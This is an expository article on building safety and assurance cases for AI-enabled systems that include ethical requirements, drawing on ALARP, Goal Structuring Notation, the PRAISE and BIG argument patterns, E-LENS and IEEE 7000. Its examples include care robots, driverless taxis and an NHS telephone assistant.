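# Linking ethical requirements to system-level safety cases for AI-enabled systems

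## Safety cases, ethical requirements and the gap between them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and engineers now write them for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Ethical requirements cover matters such as fairness, privacy, dignity and respect for people's choices, which safety engineers have mostly treated as outside their responsibility. Linking the two means including ethical requirements in the safety argument and tracing them through design, training, testing and operation.

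A care robot illustrates why one might link ethical requirements to a safety case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the user cooks pasta, and it calls emergency support if it detects the user lying on the floor. Suppose the user has fallen, the robot asks whether to call for help, and the user refuses. Under a requirement written only to prevent physical harm, the robot should call an ambulance anyway, since the user may have a head injury without realising it, but respecting the user's choice would mean not calling.

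Someone has to decide whether the robot should call before it is placed in a home, because it will either call or not even if nobody has considered the question. Engineers therefore need a documented way to make this decision and show that they made it well. The record should cover whom they consulted, what the robot has to detect, how long it waits and what happened in the tests. A regulator or the user's daughter should be able to find the reasoning and dispute it.

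### Basic terms

*ALARP "at a glance"*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines hazard and risk. A *hazard* is something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. A *risk* is the likelihood that a hazard will cause those effects, together with a measure of how bad they are. A statement of risk therefore needs both a likelihood and a harm, as in "a British worker has a yearly chance of less than one in 100,000 of dying in an accident at work". An *ethical hazard* is a potential source of ethical harm, such as loss of privacy, dignity or fair treatment, whether or not anyone is physically hurt. A care robot's fall-detection camera is an example, because it also films the user's visitors.

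A *requirement* states what the system or its operators must do or avoid, specifically enough to be checked. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires with a neural network, a model that learns its task from examples. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the alert service must locate an active fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the fires that the instrument captures in the area of interest. An *ethical requirement* is a requirement derived from an ethical principle, for instance that the robot must ask its user before it calls in an outsider.

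*Flow-down* means breaking a high-level requirement into requirements on subsystems, software, data and people while keeping its intent. Engineers divide the three hours among the satellite's pass, the onboard analysis and the relay through a ground station. Keeping the intent of a requirement is harder than dividing a number. If "respect the user's refusal" becomes "report whether the user said yes" in the speech software's requirements, the rest of the system can't distinguish refusal from silence, and every component can pass its tests while the robot leaves an unconscious person on the floor.

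*Traceability* means recording the links between a principle or hazard and the requirements, design and test evidence, so that a reviewer can follow them in either direction. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* gives the example of a car developer who wants to avoid harming children and therefore picks components that are better at telling children from adults. With a traceable record, a reviewer can get from that principle to the component, or from an unusually expensive component back to the principle.

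The *operating context* is the set of places, users, tasks and conditions to which the safety claim applies. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical example of driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations in an area five miles wide. The context includes typical traffic, pedestrian flow and the local population. A reviewer could infer little from good results there about how the same taxi would perform on a mountain road.

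*ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British test for whether a risk is low enough. It comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazardous activity must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In two extreme examples from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when it costs more than it is worth, unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE inspectors mostly compare what they find with established good practice rather than apply a formula. Where a technology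 is too new to have established good practice, as is the case for many AI-enabled systems, the operator has to argue from first principles.

### How a safety case works

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Safety cases and security cases are both assurance cases. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram as well as writing it out, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The reference text for GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body.

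A small argument about the care robot needs four kinds of node. A rectangle at the top holds the claim, which GSN users call a goal: "The robot summons help in time when its user falls." A box with rounded ends beside it holds the context: "One adult with mild impairments, living alone." A parallelogram below the claim holds the strategy, which explains how the lower parts of the argument support the upper ones: "Argument over each hazard that could delay help." Evidence can directly support only a claim, so the next node down is a second rectangle, perhaps "The robot detects falls in every room it can enter." A circle at the bottom refers to the evidence: "Report of the fall-detection trials." Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow ones show context. Authors can also attach an assumption, such as "The team has found every credible hazard", which is often the statement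 a sceptical reader should check first.

The working group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and it leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate. If the trials used only healthy young volunteers who fell on to mats, for example, that would be a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim in the case. The team would then have to run new trials or narrow the claim. Teams seldom build a case from scratch, since they can fill in an *argument pattern*, a reusable template of claims, for their own system.

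### Origins in British regulation

Safety cases came out of disasters. According to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International, the Windscale fire of 1957, in which a plutonium-producing pile burned for several hours, led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to 1965, the year of the Act that still governs nuclear sites. A standard licence condition now requires operators to produce an adequate safety case, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men, as Wilkinson (2002) recounts in *Safety Cases*. The railways adopted the approach after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. High-rise housing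 was last, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities traces the Building Safety Act of 2022 to the review that the government ordered after that fire.

In all of these regimes, regulators set goals and the people who create a risk show how they meet them. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, contrasts two British rules on machinery. A 1965 rule required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a power press after its tools were set. A 1961 rule required only that dangerous parts be securely fenced, and left the means to the factory. A safety case extends the second approach. The operator chooses the controls and demonstrates that the risks are ALARP, and an independent regulator challenges the demonstration. Critics object that little firm evidence shows that safety cases work. The division of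 labour nevertheless suits ethical requirements, since no regulator could write down in advance how every robot should respond to every refusal.

### Four principles and two kinds of ethics

Between 2014 and 2019, public and private bodies published more than 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI. Porter and colleagues note that these overlap substantially with four principles long familiar in biomedical ethics. *Beneficence* means that using the system should benefit the people it affects. *Non-maleficence* means that it should not cause them unjustified harm. *Respect for human autonomy* protects their capacity to live and act according to their own reasons. *Justice* means that benefits and risks should be distributed equitably among them. Transparency supports these four principles, because nobody can judge whether they are met without accessible information about the developers'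 decisions and how the system works.

For the fallen user, beneficence and non-maleficence favour making the call, while autonomy favours not making it. Justice raises the question of whether the robot recognises a refusal as reliably when the speaker has slurred speech or a strong accent, which a designer might overlook. Avoiding harm is an ethical aim, so every safety concern is also an ethical concern, though some ethical concerns are not about safety.

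Many other values fit under the four principles, with consent and dignity under autonomy, and privacy and security under non-maleficence. Responsibility does not fit, and Porter and colleagues leave it for a separate argument. Medical ethicists disagree about the principles. Casuists, who treat each hard case as unique and judge it by analogy with paradigm cases, think a short list dulls people's sense of what a situation demands. Porter and colleagues answer that applying principles takes judgement anyway, and that comparison with other cases can inform it. They regard the four principles as a credible basis for their argument pattern, PRAISE, but accept that other sets might also work. Habli and colleagues use PRAISE as the ethical layer of their BIG argument.

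Menon and Alexander distinguish *engineering ethics*, the professional conduct of developers, including honesty, rigour, accuracy and respect for law and the public interest, from *implemented ethics*, the ethics embodied in a system's behaviour. Implemented ethics includes how the system balances one risk against another, and safety against privacy or trust. They illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars, each travelling between a small car and a truck. One keeps closer to the small car because the self-driving car's own passengers would fare better in that collision. The other keeps closer to the truck because the truck's occupants have more protection. Scrupulous engineers could have built either car, so evidence about their conduct, such as audit records and codes of conduct, doesn't show whom the car protects. That requires the car's specification and test results.

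### Purpose-specific and general-purpose models

The kind of AI model in a system affects when anyone can write requirements for it. Developers train and test a *purpose-specific model*, such as the wildfire detector or a network that identifies pedestrians, for one defined function. They know the hazard before they collect any data, so they can derive the required accuracy from the harm they want to prevent and choose training and test data to match.

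Developers build a *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, without a particular final system in mind, and others later adapt it to a role. The developers therefore cannot know whether it will draft emails or talk to someone who has fallen at home. They can supply evidence about the model's general capabilities and safeguards from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Whoever puts the model into a product has to connect that evidence to the product's operating context. One robot may well contain both kinds of model, such as a purpose-specific fall detector and a language model that asks the user what happened.

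### Where the principles and the safety case fail to meet

Lists of ethical principles are too abstract to test. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI names human dignity and human oversight among its values and principles. Calinescu and colleagues observe that translating these into requirements is a substantial task for each application, whether a dressing robot, a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis system. For a dressing robot, dignity might become a requirement to close the curtains before the user undresses, which a test engineer can check in a trial. Habli and colleagues find few practical methods for deriving such requirements from principles.

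Munn, a critic whose objections Porter and colleagues discuss, calls ethical principles meaningless because their contested terms go unexplained, isolated because engineers ignore them at work, and toothless because nobody enforces them. An assurance case partly addresses the first two complaints, because whoever writes it must define its terms and cite engineering evidence. On enforcement, Porter and colleagues rely on their expectation that regulators will increasingly consider ethical frameworks when approving systems.

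Safety engineering has the opposite weakness, because its established methods of hazard analysis tend to start from sources of physical harm. *Preparing a safety case report*, the British government's guidance on high-rise housing, defines building safety risks as only the spread of fire or smoke and structural failure. It does ask for a profile of the residents, but the purpose is to establish who would need help to get out. ALARP has a similar limit. It is already a kind of ethical judgement, weighted towards the person at risk, but the test in *Edwards* weighs physical risk against money, time or trouble, so it doesn't account for a user's wish to be left alone.

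Menon and Alexander also point out that engineers have historically had no mechanism for recording the ethical reasons for prioritising one risk over another. This omission is harder to spot because the paperwork can look complete. Several designs of one system can all be ALARP overall and still spread the risk differently. If developers make a car's object detector more sensitive, for example, the car misses fewer real obstacles but also brakes for ones that aren't there, and erratic braking causes other collisions. Choosing a setting means prioritising one of these risks, and project managers routinely justify such choices by cost or technical convenience. Nuclear standards do call for explicit balancing of risks, but much safety guidance outside that industry offers little help with it. A care robot that always calls and one that asks first might both pass the ALARP test, and the file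 would then contain detection rates and response times but not the reason the user's refusal did or did not count.

Teams close the gap in a series of steps, often returning to earlier ones. Developers widen the top claim from safety to ethical acceptability in a stated context. They work with the people affected to identify ethical as well as physical hazards and to turn principles into rules of the form "when X then Y unless Z". They decide who will bear the remaining risk and record why. Engineers then assign the requirements to hardware, software, training data and human operators, collect test evidence, monitor the system in use, and submit the argument to independent reviewers. Software can check whether the rules contradict one another and whether a formal model of the robot's design obeys them, but people have to judge whether the rules do justice to dignity or consent, and those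 consulted may never agree. If they don't, Calinescu and colleagues would halt the project, and they count the cancellation as a good outcome.

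## Placing the safety case inside an ethical argument

A team that wants ethics in its safety case first has to choose the top claim. It could keep "the robot is acceptably safe" and treat privacy and consent as limits on how the robot achieves safety. It could instead claim that using the robot is ethically acceptable, and make safety part of the support. Or it could write two separate cases. The choice determines what counts as a reason in the argument. If the top claim is about safety, the fallen user's refusal of an ambulance matters only through its effect on the risk of injury, for instance because a user who feels overruled might switch the robot off. The refusal counts in its own right if the top claim is about ethical acceptability, even if respecting it makes nobody safer.

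Habli and colleagues take the second approach in their BIG argument. They reason that claims about safety depend on claims about other principles, such as fairness and transparency. These principles also conflict, so someone has to make the trade-offs openly, which a claim about safety alone does not allow for.

### The architecture of the BIG argument

The BIG argument consists of modules, each an argument that can be read on its own. The top module is an ethics argument, supported by one or more system safety arguments. The number depends on the product. For example, an AI navigation aid for aircraft might need one for ground equipment and another for onboard equipment. Each system argument covers the whole system's hazards, its backup and monitoring equipment, and the people who supervise it.

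Each system argument has one or more arguments about AI models below it. For each model, the team picks either the purpose-specific or the general-purpose template. An optional link joins the two, because developers often build a purpose-specific model on a general-purpose one. For example, a hospital might connect a language model to its treatment guidelines so that the model retrieves relevant passages before it answers. The team could justify that arrangement in the purpose-specific module and cover the language model's underlying capabilities and safeguards in the general-purpose one. The general-purpose module is more tentative, but the other three reuse patterns from the University of York: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for the system and AMLAS for purpose-specific models.

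For the care robot, the top claim would be that using it in this person's home is ethically acceptable. The system claim would be that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, including when something takes it outside its operating context. The model claim would be that the fall detector meets the requirements the system places on it.

This architecture has a gap that matters for ethical requirements. The top claim in the system module concerns safety, and no lower module has a top claim that the robot protects visitors' privacy or obtains consent. Habli and colleagues do include some ethical material in the lower modules, such as a method for finding rare subgroups that a classifier is likely to misjudge. But a team that filled in the templates literally would pass only safety requirements to its engineers. The team has to add the privacy and consent requirements itself,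 or the engineering work will not support those parts of the ethical argument.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A *balanced* argument relates safety to other values, in discussion with the people affected or their representatives, and does not unjustifiably sacrifice fairness or autonomy for safety. For example, cameras in every room might detect more falls, but the team would have to justify filming the user in the bathroom.

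In an *integrated* argument, a reader can trace how social, ethical and technical claims bear on one another. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A drug that raises blood pressure can harm a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers therefore penalise the model in training for recommending the drug to such patients, and the argument links the clinical claim to that penalty.

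A *grounded* argument applies long-established safety practice, in which engineers derive requirements from hazards, match the controls to the size of the risk and judge safety in a particular context. The emphasis on grounding is partly a response to work on safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such work for borrowing the term "safety case" while departing from the practice behind it, and for seldom treating the case as a tool for reducing harm throughout a system's life.

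A reviewer can check integration fairly rigorously by following the links, and can also check grounding, at least where a recognised practice exists. Balance is a matter of judgement, which the team exercises in the ethics module.

### Inside the ethics module

The top claim of PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in the intended context. Porter and colleagues make the claim about use because people can misuse even an impeccably designed system. A claim about use also covers development, since people cannot acceptably use a system that was developed unethically.

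Porter and colleagues count a use as ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and belongs to the social contract tradition, in which an arrangement is justified if free and equal people would agree to it. The result depends on the reasons people have for objecting, rather than on how many object. A resident may object to driverless taxis because she dislikes their colour without defeating the claim that their use is acceptable, but that claim may still fail if nobody objects because nobody told the residents. Porter and colleagues accept that this test is stricter than most proposed regulation.

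The justice module directly supports the top claim. The modules on benefit, harm and autonomy support the justice module, and the transparency module supports all the others. A team works through the modules from the bottom up. Porter and colleagues illustrate each module with hypothetical driverless taxis.

In the *benefit* module, the team names the groups that stand to gain and makes a claim for each benefit, such as "passengers can get around the city more easily" or "fewer pedestrians are hurt". For each claim, it classifies the benefit, gives evidence of how likely it is and assesses how much it matters to that group, perhaps by consulting passengers. It also commits to monitoring the benefit for as long as the service runs. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why likelihood matters: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

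The *harm* module has the same structure, with severity in place of importance. Its claims cover much more than collisions. The taxis might make people anxious, film passers-by, or detect some pedestrians less reliably because the training images didn't represent the local population. The team has to show that it has managed each hazard and will keep monitoring it. Some harm can be justified, for instance if the risk is small or the people who bear it also benefit. Measurement is the weak point, because engineers have scales for injuries, but Porter and colleagues leave open how to rate a loss of privacy or economic exclusion, and how much of either is tolerable.

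The *autonomy* module covers only people in close contact with the system, such as passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. It contains five claims about each of these groups:

- The taxi does not unduly nudge or coerce them.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to features of the situation that they would want it to respond to. A woman travelling alone at night might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.
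- They can give informed consent or opt out.
- They can physically stop or avoid the taxi if it malfunctions.

Consent is the hardest of these to support. Nobody can ask every pedestrian, so Porter and colleagues accept consent from a trustworthy regulator on pedestrians' behalf. This is a large concession, because it makes the claim easiest to satisfy for the people with the least choice. Physical control is also complicated, because it may be better for a failing taxi to stop by itself before handing over control. Otherwise its passengers could become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for events they could hardly control.

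The *transparency* module concerns both the machine and the people who made it. The taxi might warn a remote operator that it will make an emergency stop unless the weather improves or a human takes over. If the taxis repeatedly failed to hand over control in certain places, investigators would need to know why the developers chose or altered the training data. Porter and colleagues judge such information by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which require it to be true, relevant, clear and given in the right amount. They do not yet have a method for deciding what the right amount is.

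### How the justice module combines the results

The benefit, harm and autonomy modules each produce a matrix, a table showing what each group gains, risks or gives up. In the justice module, the team combines the three matrices to argue that the distribution is equitable across everyone affected. An equitable distribution takes existing injustices into account, so equal shares might not be equitable. The following table arranges part of the taxi example by group.

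| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Possible limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, perhaps lower cost | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Taxi ignores what matters to them, such as who shares the ride |
| Pedestrians and residents | Fewer injuries, cleaner air | Injury, biased detection, being filmed | Pressure to change daily habits, little chance to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None named | Loss of work | Little control over vehicles around them |
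| Developer and operator | Revenue | Financial, legal and reputational loss | Outside this matrix |

The team first has to eliminate unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group may bear risk and get nothing in return, which rules out the drivers' row as it stands. A group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit must receive more benefit or some other compensation. Pedestrians might be in this position if their only gain were a slight improvement in safety. Nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The team can change the system, its use or its surroundings to remove such a combination. If it can't, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable.

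A reviewer can do part of this almost mechanically, by looking for a row that contains a risk and no benefit. But the result depends on how the team groups people into rows. Porter and colleagues' list of risk-bearers puts taxi drivers in one group with pedestrians and residents, who do benefit, so that row would hide the taxi drivers' lack of benefit. A reviewer should therefore also look within each group for people whose position differs sharply from the rest.

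The next claim is that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A service can benefit passengers as a whole while excluding disabled people who can't get into the cars. It might also displace cheaper transport, so residents on low incomes have to go further to find a fare they can afford. The team could miss both problems by looking only at averages, so it has to study who lives in the area and how they travel now.

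Finally, the team has to justify the trade-offs that remain. Porter and colleagues propose *reflective equilibrium*, a procedure adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. A multidisciplinary team reviews the three matrices with the affected groups, or with representatives those groups trust. Together they repeatedly compare their intuitions about particular problems, ethical principles, and practical facts such as cost and law, and propose adjustments. They reach equilibrium when everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise.

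In the taxi example, the participants might agree on condition that:

- the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if quality falls below an agreed threshold;
- planners modify the area for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians;
- the team consults residents again about whether the taxis are changing their daily behaviour;
- the developers and the operator guarantee passengers' privacy;
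- the drivers receive compensation, such as retraining or other work.

Each condition can become a requirement with an owner and a test, which is the main practical attraction of the procedure.

Powerful participants could still dominate the meeting. Rawls would have people choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, as if they didn't know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that an operator's finance director could do this in a workshop. They would rather have participants seek terms that others with the same aim could accept, with an independent person such as an ethicist keeping the discussion to that aim. Even then, the participants' agreement is only evidence for the top claim, because they may have been tired or badly informed, and the people they represent may have reasonable objections that nobody raised. A reviewer can verify who attended, what they saw and what changed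 as a result, but must still judge whether the outcome is fair.

### Other ways to build the argument

PRAISE gives participants a structure designed in advance. Porter and colleagues call it a hybrid, because affected people help to fill it in and may revise it. The method in Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) begins instead with a goal such as fairness or sustainability. Developers and affected people then work out together what the goal means for their project, which claims would show that it has been met and what evidence would support those claims. Burr and Leslie argue that participation gives the result moral legitimacy and guards against "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as publicity. They also object to relying on a toolbox of audits and documentation forms, because audits tend to come after the important design decisions. The method is now called Trustworthy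 and Ethical Assurance and comes with open-source software.

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, apply it to a model that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes are likely to develop high blood pressure. The top claim is that the system is fair. A single statistic isn't enough to show this, though many researchers would use one, such as whether the model gives the same proportion of each group a high-risk label. In the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, journalists at ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Each side used a recognised measure of fairness, so a developer has to argue for the measure it uses.

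Kaas and colleagues spread the argument across the system's life. At the design stage, the case might claim that a suitably diverse team defined the problem, with records of its meetings as evidence. During development, the researchers had cut 476,000 patient records to 42,000 and filled some gaps with averages from other patients. The case would have to explain why this does not disadvantage patients with sparse records. The researchers had also chosen popular types of model and their software's default performance measures, and the case would have to justify both choices on grounds other than habit. For deployment, the claims extend to clinicians, so someone must decide whether doctors will be punished for wrongly overruling the model and whether they will have time to monitor it.

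This approach is good at finding early the questions that a ready-made template might miss. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes its use on another kind of product, including wellness apps and wearable devices. But the diabetes example mostly identifies where a justification is needed and is not a finished case. A case about fairness alone also has nowhere to weigh fairness against safety. If every project designs its own structure, a regulator will find it hard to compare them.

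*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts with what users require and derives requirements that can be tested. It adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method common in safety-critical engineering. In the worked example, the ethical loss to avoid is that the system can no longer explain its choices in a way that users understand. One hazard that could lead to this loss is a wrong explanation, and one possible cause is unsuitable data. The analysis therefore requires that the data used to evaluate the explanations resemble the system's real inputs, which testers can check without access to the system's internal workings. Suppliers then answer a checklist based on such requirements, and an ethics validator sends answers back until they are satisfactory. A regulator checks the result and can reopen it.

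Of these approaches, E-LENS gives the clearest path from an ethical concern to an engineering test. One of its four main principles is accountability, which PRAISE does not cover. Zhou and Chen tried E-LENS on a tool that shortlists job applicants, with requirements such as freedom from gender bias and transparent decisions. They describe the process but report no results, so the trial shows that a team can operate the platform, but not whether it made shortlisting fairer.

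Starting from users also risks overlooking others whom the system affects. Zhou and Chen define AI users as those who rely on the system to inform their decisions, which in recruitment means the employer. Applicants have the most at stake, but they have no category of their own among the seven stakeholder groups. They would fall under the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of how the parties depend on one another. Applicants therefore rely on someone else to ask for the requirements that protect them, such as one against gender bias.

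The remaining option is a separate ethics case beside the safety case. Kaas, Porter and colleagues used PRAISE in roughly this way in *Ethics in conversation* (2023), for an automated assistant called Dora. Dora telephones patients, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service were already using it. The developer had analysed how Dora could fail, and two health service standards governed its clinical safety. The ethics team relied on this evidence for its claims about physical harm and spent its four workshops on wider ethical questions.

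The workshops identified risks to front-line clinicians, who had received less attention than patients, hospitals or the developer. If Dora takes the simple calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner, and trainees may lose routine practice. Clinicians might also take the blame for the mistakes of a system their employer chose. The team proposed clearer rules on responsibility and more opportunities for professional development. It also suggested offering calls from a human to patients whom Dora serves badly, such as those with complicated needs.

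Kaas and colleagues call these results interim. Three of the authors worked for Dora's developer. The team held the workshops largely among themselves, with early help from two other people, and planned to bring in patient representatives, front-line clinicians and regulators later. They found no clear case of an unacceptable role combination, but this finding assumed that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", a word they had yet to define for a health service in which clinicians seldom choose their own systems. The trial supports the claim that PRAISE can reveal neglected problems, but it is much weaker evidence that PRAISE can settle them.

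A separate ethics case leaves an approved safety file intact, and a safety regulator can read that file without ruling on justice. But the two can become inconsistent. If the developer later adjusted Dora to refer fewer patients, engineers would update the safety file, but nobody would have to reconsider which patients now go without a human call. The BIG architecture offers a way to avoid this, because an existing safety case can serve as the system module under a new ethics argument. For a product that already needs safety approval, this looks like the best arrangement, provided that people from outside the company help to develop the ethics argument, as Burr and Leslie would insist.

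### Missing values and double counting

Four principles from medical ethics may be too few for every kind of system, or too closely tied to one culture. Porter and colleagues reply in part that sustainability fits under benefit, and they expect trust and solidarity to follow if a team puts the other principles into practice. Participants in the reflective equilibrium may also bring in other principles. Any fixed list will leave something out. Zhou and Chen note that published sets of guidelines converge on similar values, but no single principle appears explicitly in all of them.

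The cultural form of the objection is harder to answer, because it concerns how the principles are understood as well as how many there are. Autonomy in PRAISE centres on a person's own reasons. In a family that makes decisions about an elderly parent's care together, the parent may want her children to answer for her. A robot that required her individual consent would satisfy the template but offend her and her family. The team can reinterpret the claim for that household, and Porter and colleagues intend the pattern to allow this. But people given a template with five headings tend to consider only those five. It would be safer to ask participants what matters to them before showing them the template, and to add a claim for any value it leaves out. This would borrow the main strength of the bottom-up method with little extra work.

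The other objection is that a team might count safety more than once. Safety belongs under the principle of avoiding harm, yet Habli and colleagues write that it "cuts across all argument modules". For example, human oversight is a safety measure, and respect for autonomy makes it effective. Whether a risk is proportionate is also a safety question, but they place it under justice.

The taxi example shows how this could happen, because it lists fewer pedestrian injuries as a benefit and pedestrian injury as a risk. If human-driven taxis injure ten pedestrians a year in the area and driverless ones would injure six, the benefit matrix contains the four injuries avoided and the risk matrix contains the six that remain. Someone who compared the four with the six would wrongly conclude that pedestrians lose from the change. If the team also called the six "low, compared with ten", it would count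 the same improvement twice in the driverless taxis' favour. The team can avoid both errors by stating both entries against one baseline, in this case as a fall from ten injuries to six.

Repetition does less damage in the formal argument than it would in a sum, because the modules contain conditions to meet rather than scores to add up. A large benefit to pedestrians can't make up for a failed claim about harm. Repetition is a danger in the reflective equilibrium, where people weigh the matrices against one another and may be swayed by seeing the same fact in two places. In their study of Dora, Kaas and colleagues add that benefits, risks and limits on autonomy have no common scale, so any apparent arithmetic between them would be misleading.

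In GSN, one module can cite a claim established in another. For example, the claim that pedestrians can stop a malfunctioning taxi might support both the autonomy argument and the harm argument. Stating the claim once and citing it in both is sound practice, but both arguments then depend on the same trial of the stop button. If the testers tried the button only in daylight, both arguments are weaker than they look. A reviewer can find such dependencies by tracing each module down to its evidence and noting which test reports support more than one module.

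## Identifying ethical hazards and the people affected

A safety case can address only the hazards its team has found. For example, a robot might dress a woman at home because arthritis stops her from raising her arms. It uses a camera to locate her arms and clothes, and it can call a support team whose staff can talk to her and see the camera's picture. An engineer looking for ways the robot could injure her will soon think of a sleeve pulling on a stiff shoulder. The same engineer might never consider that support staff could see her undressed during a call, because this can happen when every part of the robot is working as designed.

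The robot may also help her a lot. *Self-Wearing Adaptive Garments via Soft Robotic Unfurling* (2025) notes that people who cannot dress themselves often lose autonomy, rely more on carers and feel less dignified. The team should therefore compare each hazard with how she gets dressed now, which may mean waiting in her nightdress until a care worker arrives.

### Whom to consult

The woman is the user, but the robot affects other people too. The camera may film bystanders, such as her husband and grandchildren. Support staff may see more than they want to, and may be blamed for answering late. Workers also need to be able to object, since Habli and colleagues point out that staff can't oversee an AI system properly if they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. The robot can also affect people who never meet it. If the local council cuts care visits because robots now do the dressing, a resident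 down the road may lose her only conversation of the day. The team can find many of these people by asking who receives the camera's picture, who pays for the heating and whose job changes.

Companies find it hard to involve outsiders in identifying ethical hazards. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who deal with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Participants worried that the people present decide what counts as a risk, and one described her own team as imposing "an American lens". A product manager said that finding and briefing outsiders takes time, which conflicts with the pressure to launch.

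Some people, such as a user with advanced dementia, can't take part at all, so somebody has to speak for them. Representatives have interests of their own, though: a daughter might want a camera on all day for reassurance, while her mother wants it off. The team should talk to each of them alone and record who spoke for whom, so that a reviewer can see which views are second-hand.

### Lists of hazards and questions about values

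The quickest way to begin is with hazards that others have already encountered. *BS 8611:2023*, a guide from Britain's national standards body, BSI, describes significant ethical hazards of robots and ways to reduce the risks. It covers psychological and social hazards and leaves physical ones to existing safety standards. BSI revised the guide because new types of robot had appeared since the first edition, and its notice of the revision also mentions environmental hazards.

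The clauses of that first edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2016* (2016), follow the order of the work. The team assesses the ethical risks, chooses measures against them, builds those measures into the design, checks that they work and tells users what they need to know. For the dressing robot, the team would ask whether each listed hazard could arise in this bedroom. A list like this is useful for catching familiar problems, such as loss of privacy, that a hurried team might forget. It is less likely to reveal a problem peculiar to one household, or one that arises only when the robot, the support team and the care provider interact.

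Lists can also narrow people's attention. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes students in Vienna who assessed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group went to the shop without the list and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help on the spot and would share their location to get it. This was a classroom exercise, but it supports asking people what matters to them before showing them a list.

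IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, begins in that way. The engineers' institute approved it in 2021, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same text as an international standard. The team and a broad group of affected people first answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

- What would people gain or lose if the system were in wide use? This is the utilitarian question, and it might reveal the lost care visits.
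- How would long use affect people's character? This question comes from virtue ethics. The woman might stop attempting the buttons she can still manage.
- Which principles does the team consider so important that society should preserve them? This question comes from duty ethics. One answer might be that no stranger sees a person undressed without her agreement.

Where a culture has another ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it. In some homes, the team would then ask who may see or touch a woman while she dresses.

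A specialist called a Value Lead helps the team group the answers under core values, such as privacy. The team fills gaps from law and philosophy, because people rarely mention everything that, for instance, data protection law covers. Managers and representatives of the people affected then rank the core values. The team turns each aspect of a value into a requirement, asks what could prevent the system from meeting it and chooses a control. For example, the woman should always be able to tell whether someone is watching. She would not see an indicator light behind her back, so the robot could announce each viewer aloud. A numbered register links each value to its requirements, threats and controls.

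This process is good at finding slow social effects and benefits worth protecting. Spiekermann and Winkler report that participants in three case studies each identified 16 to 19 values on average. For one telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. But the questions do little to show how a technical fault would cause harm, and the answers may come too late. A telemedicine company that had already settled on its business purpose was reluctant to change it.

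### Unsafe actions, missing feedback and failed parts

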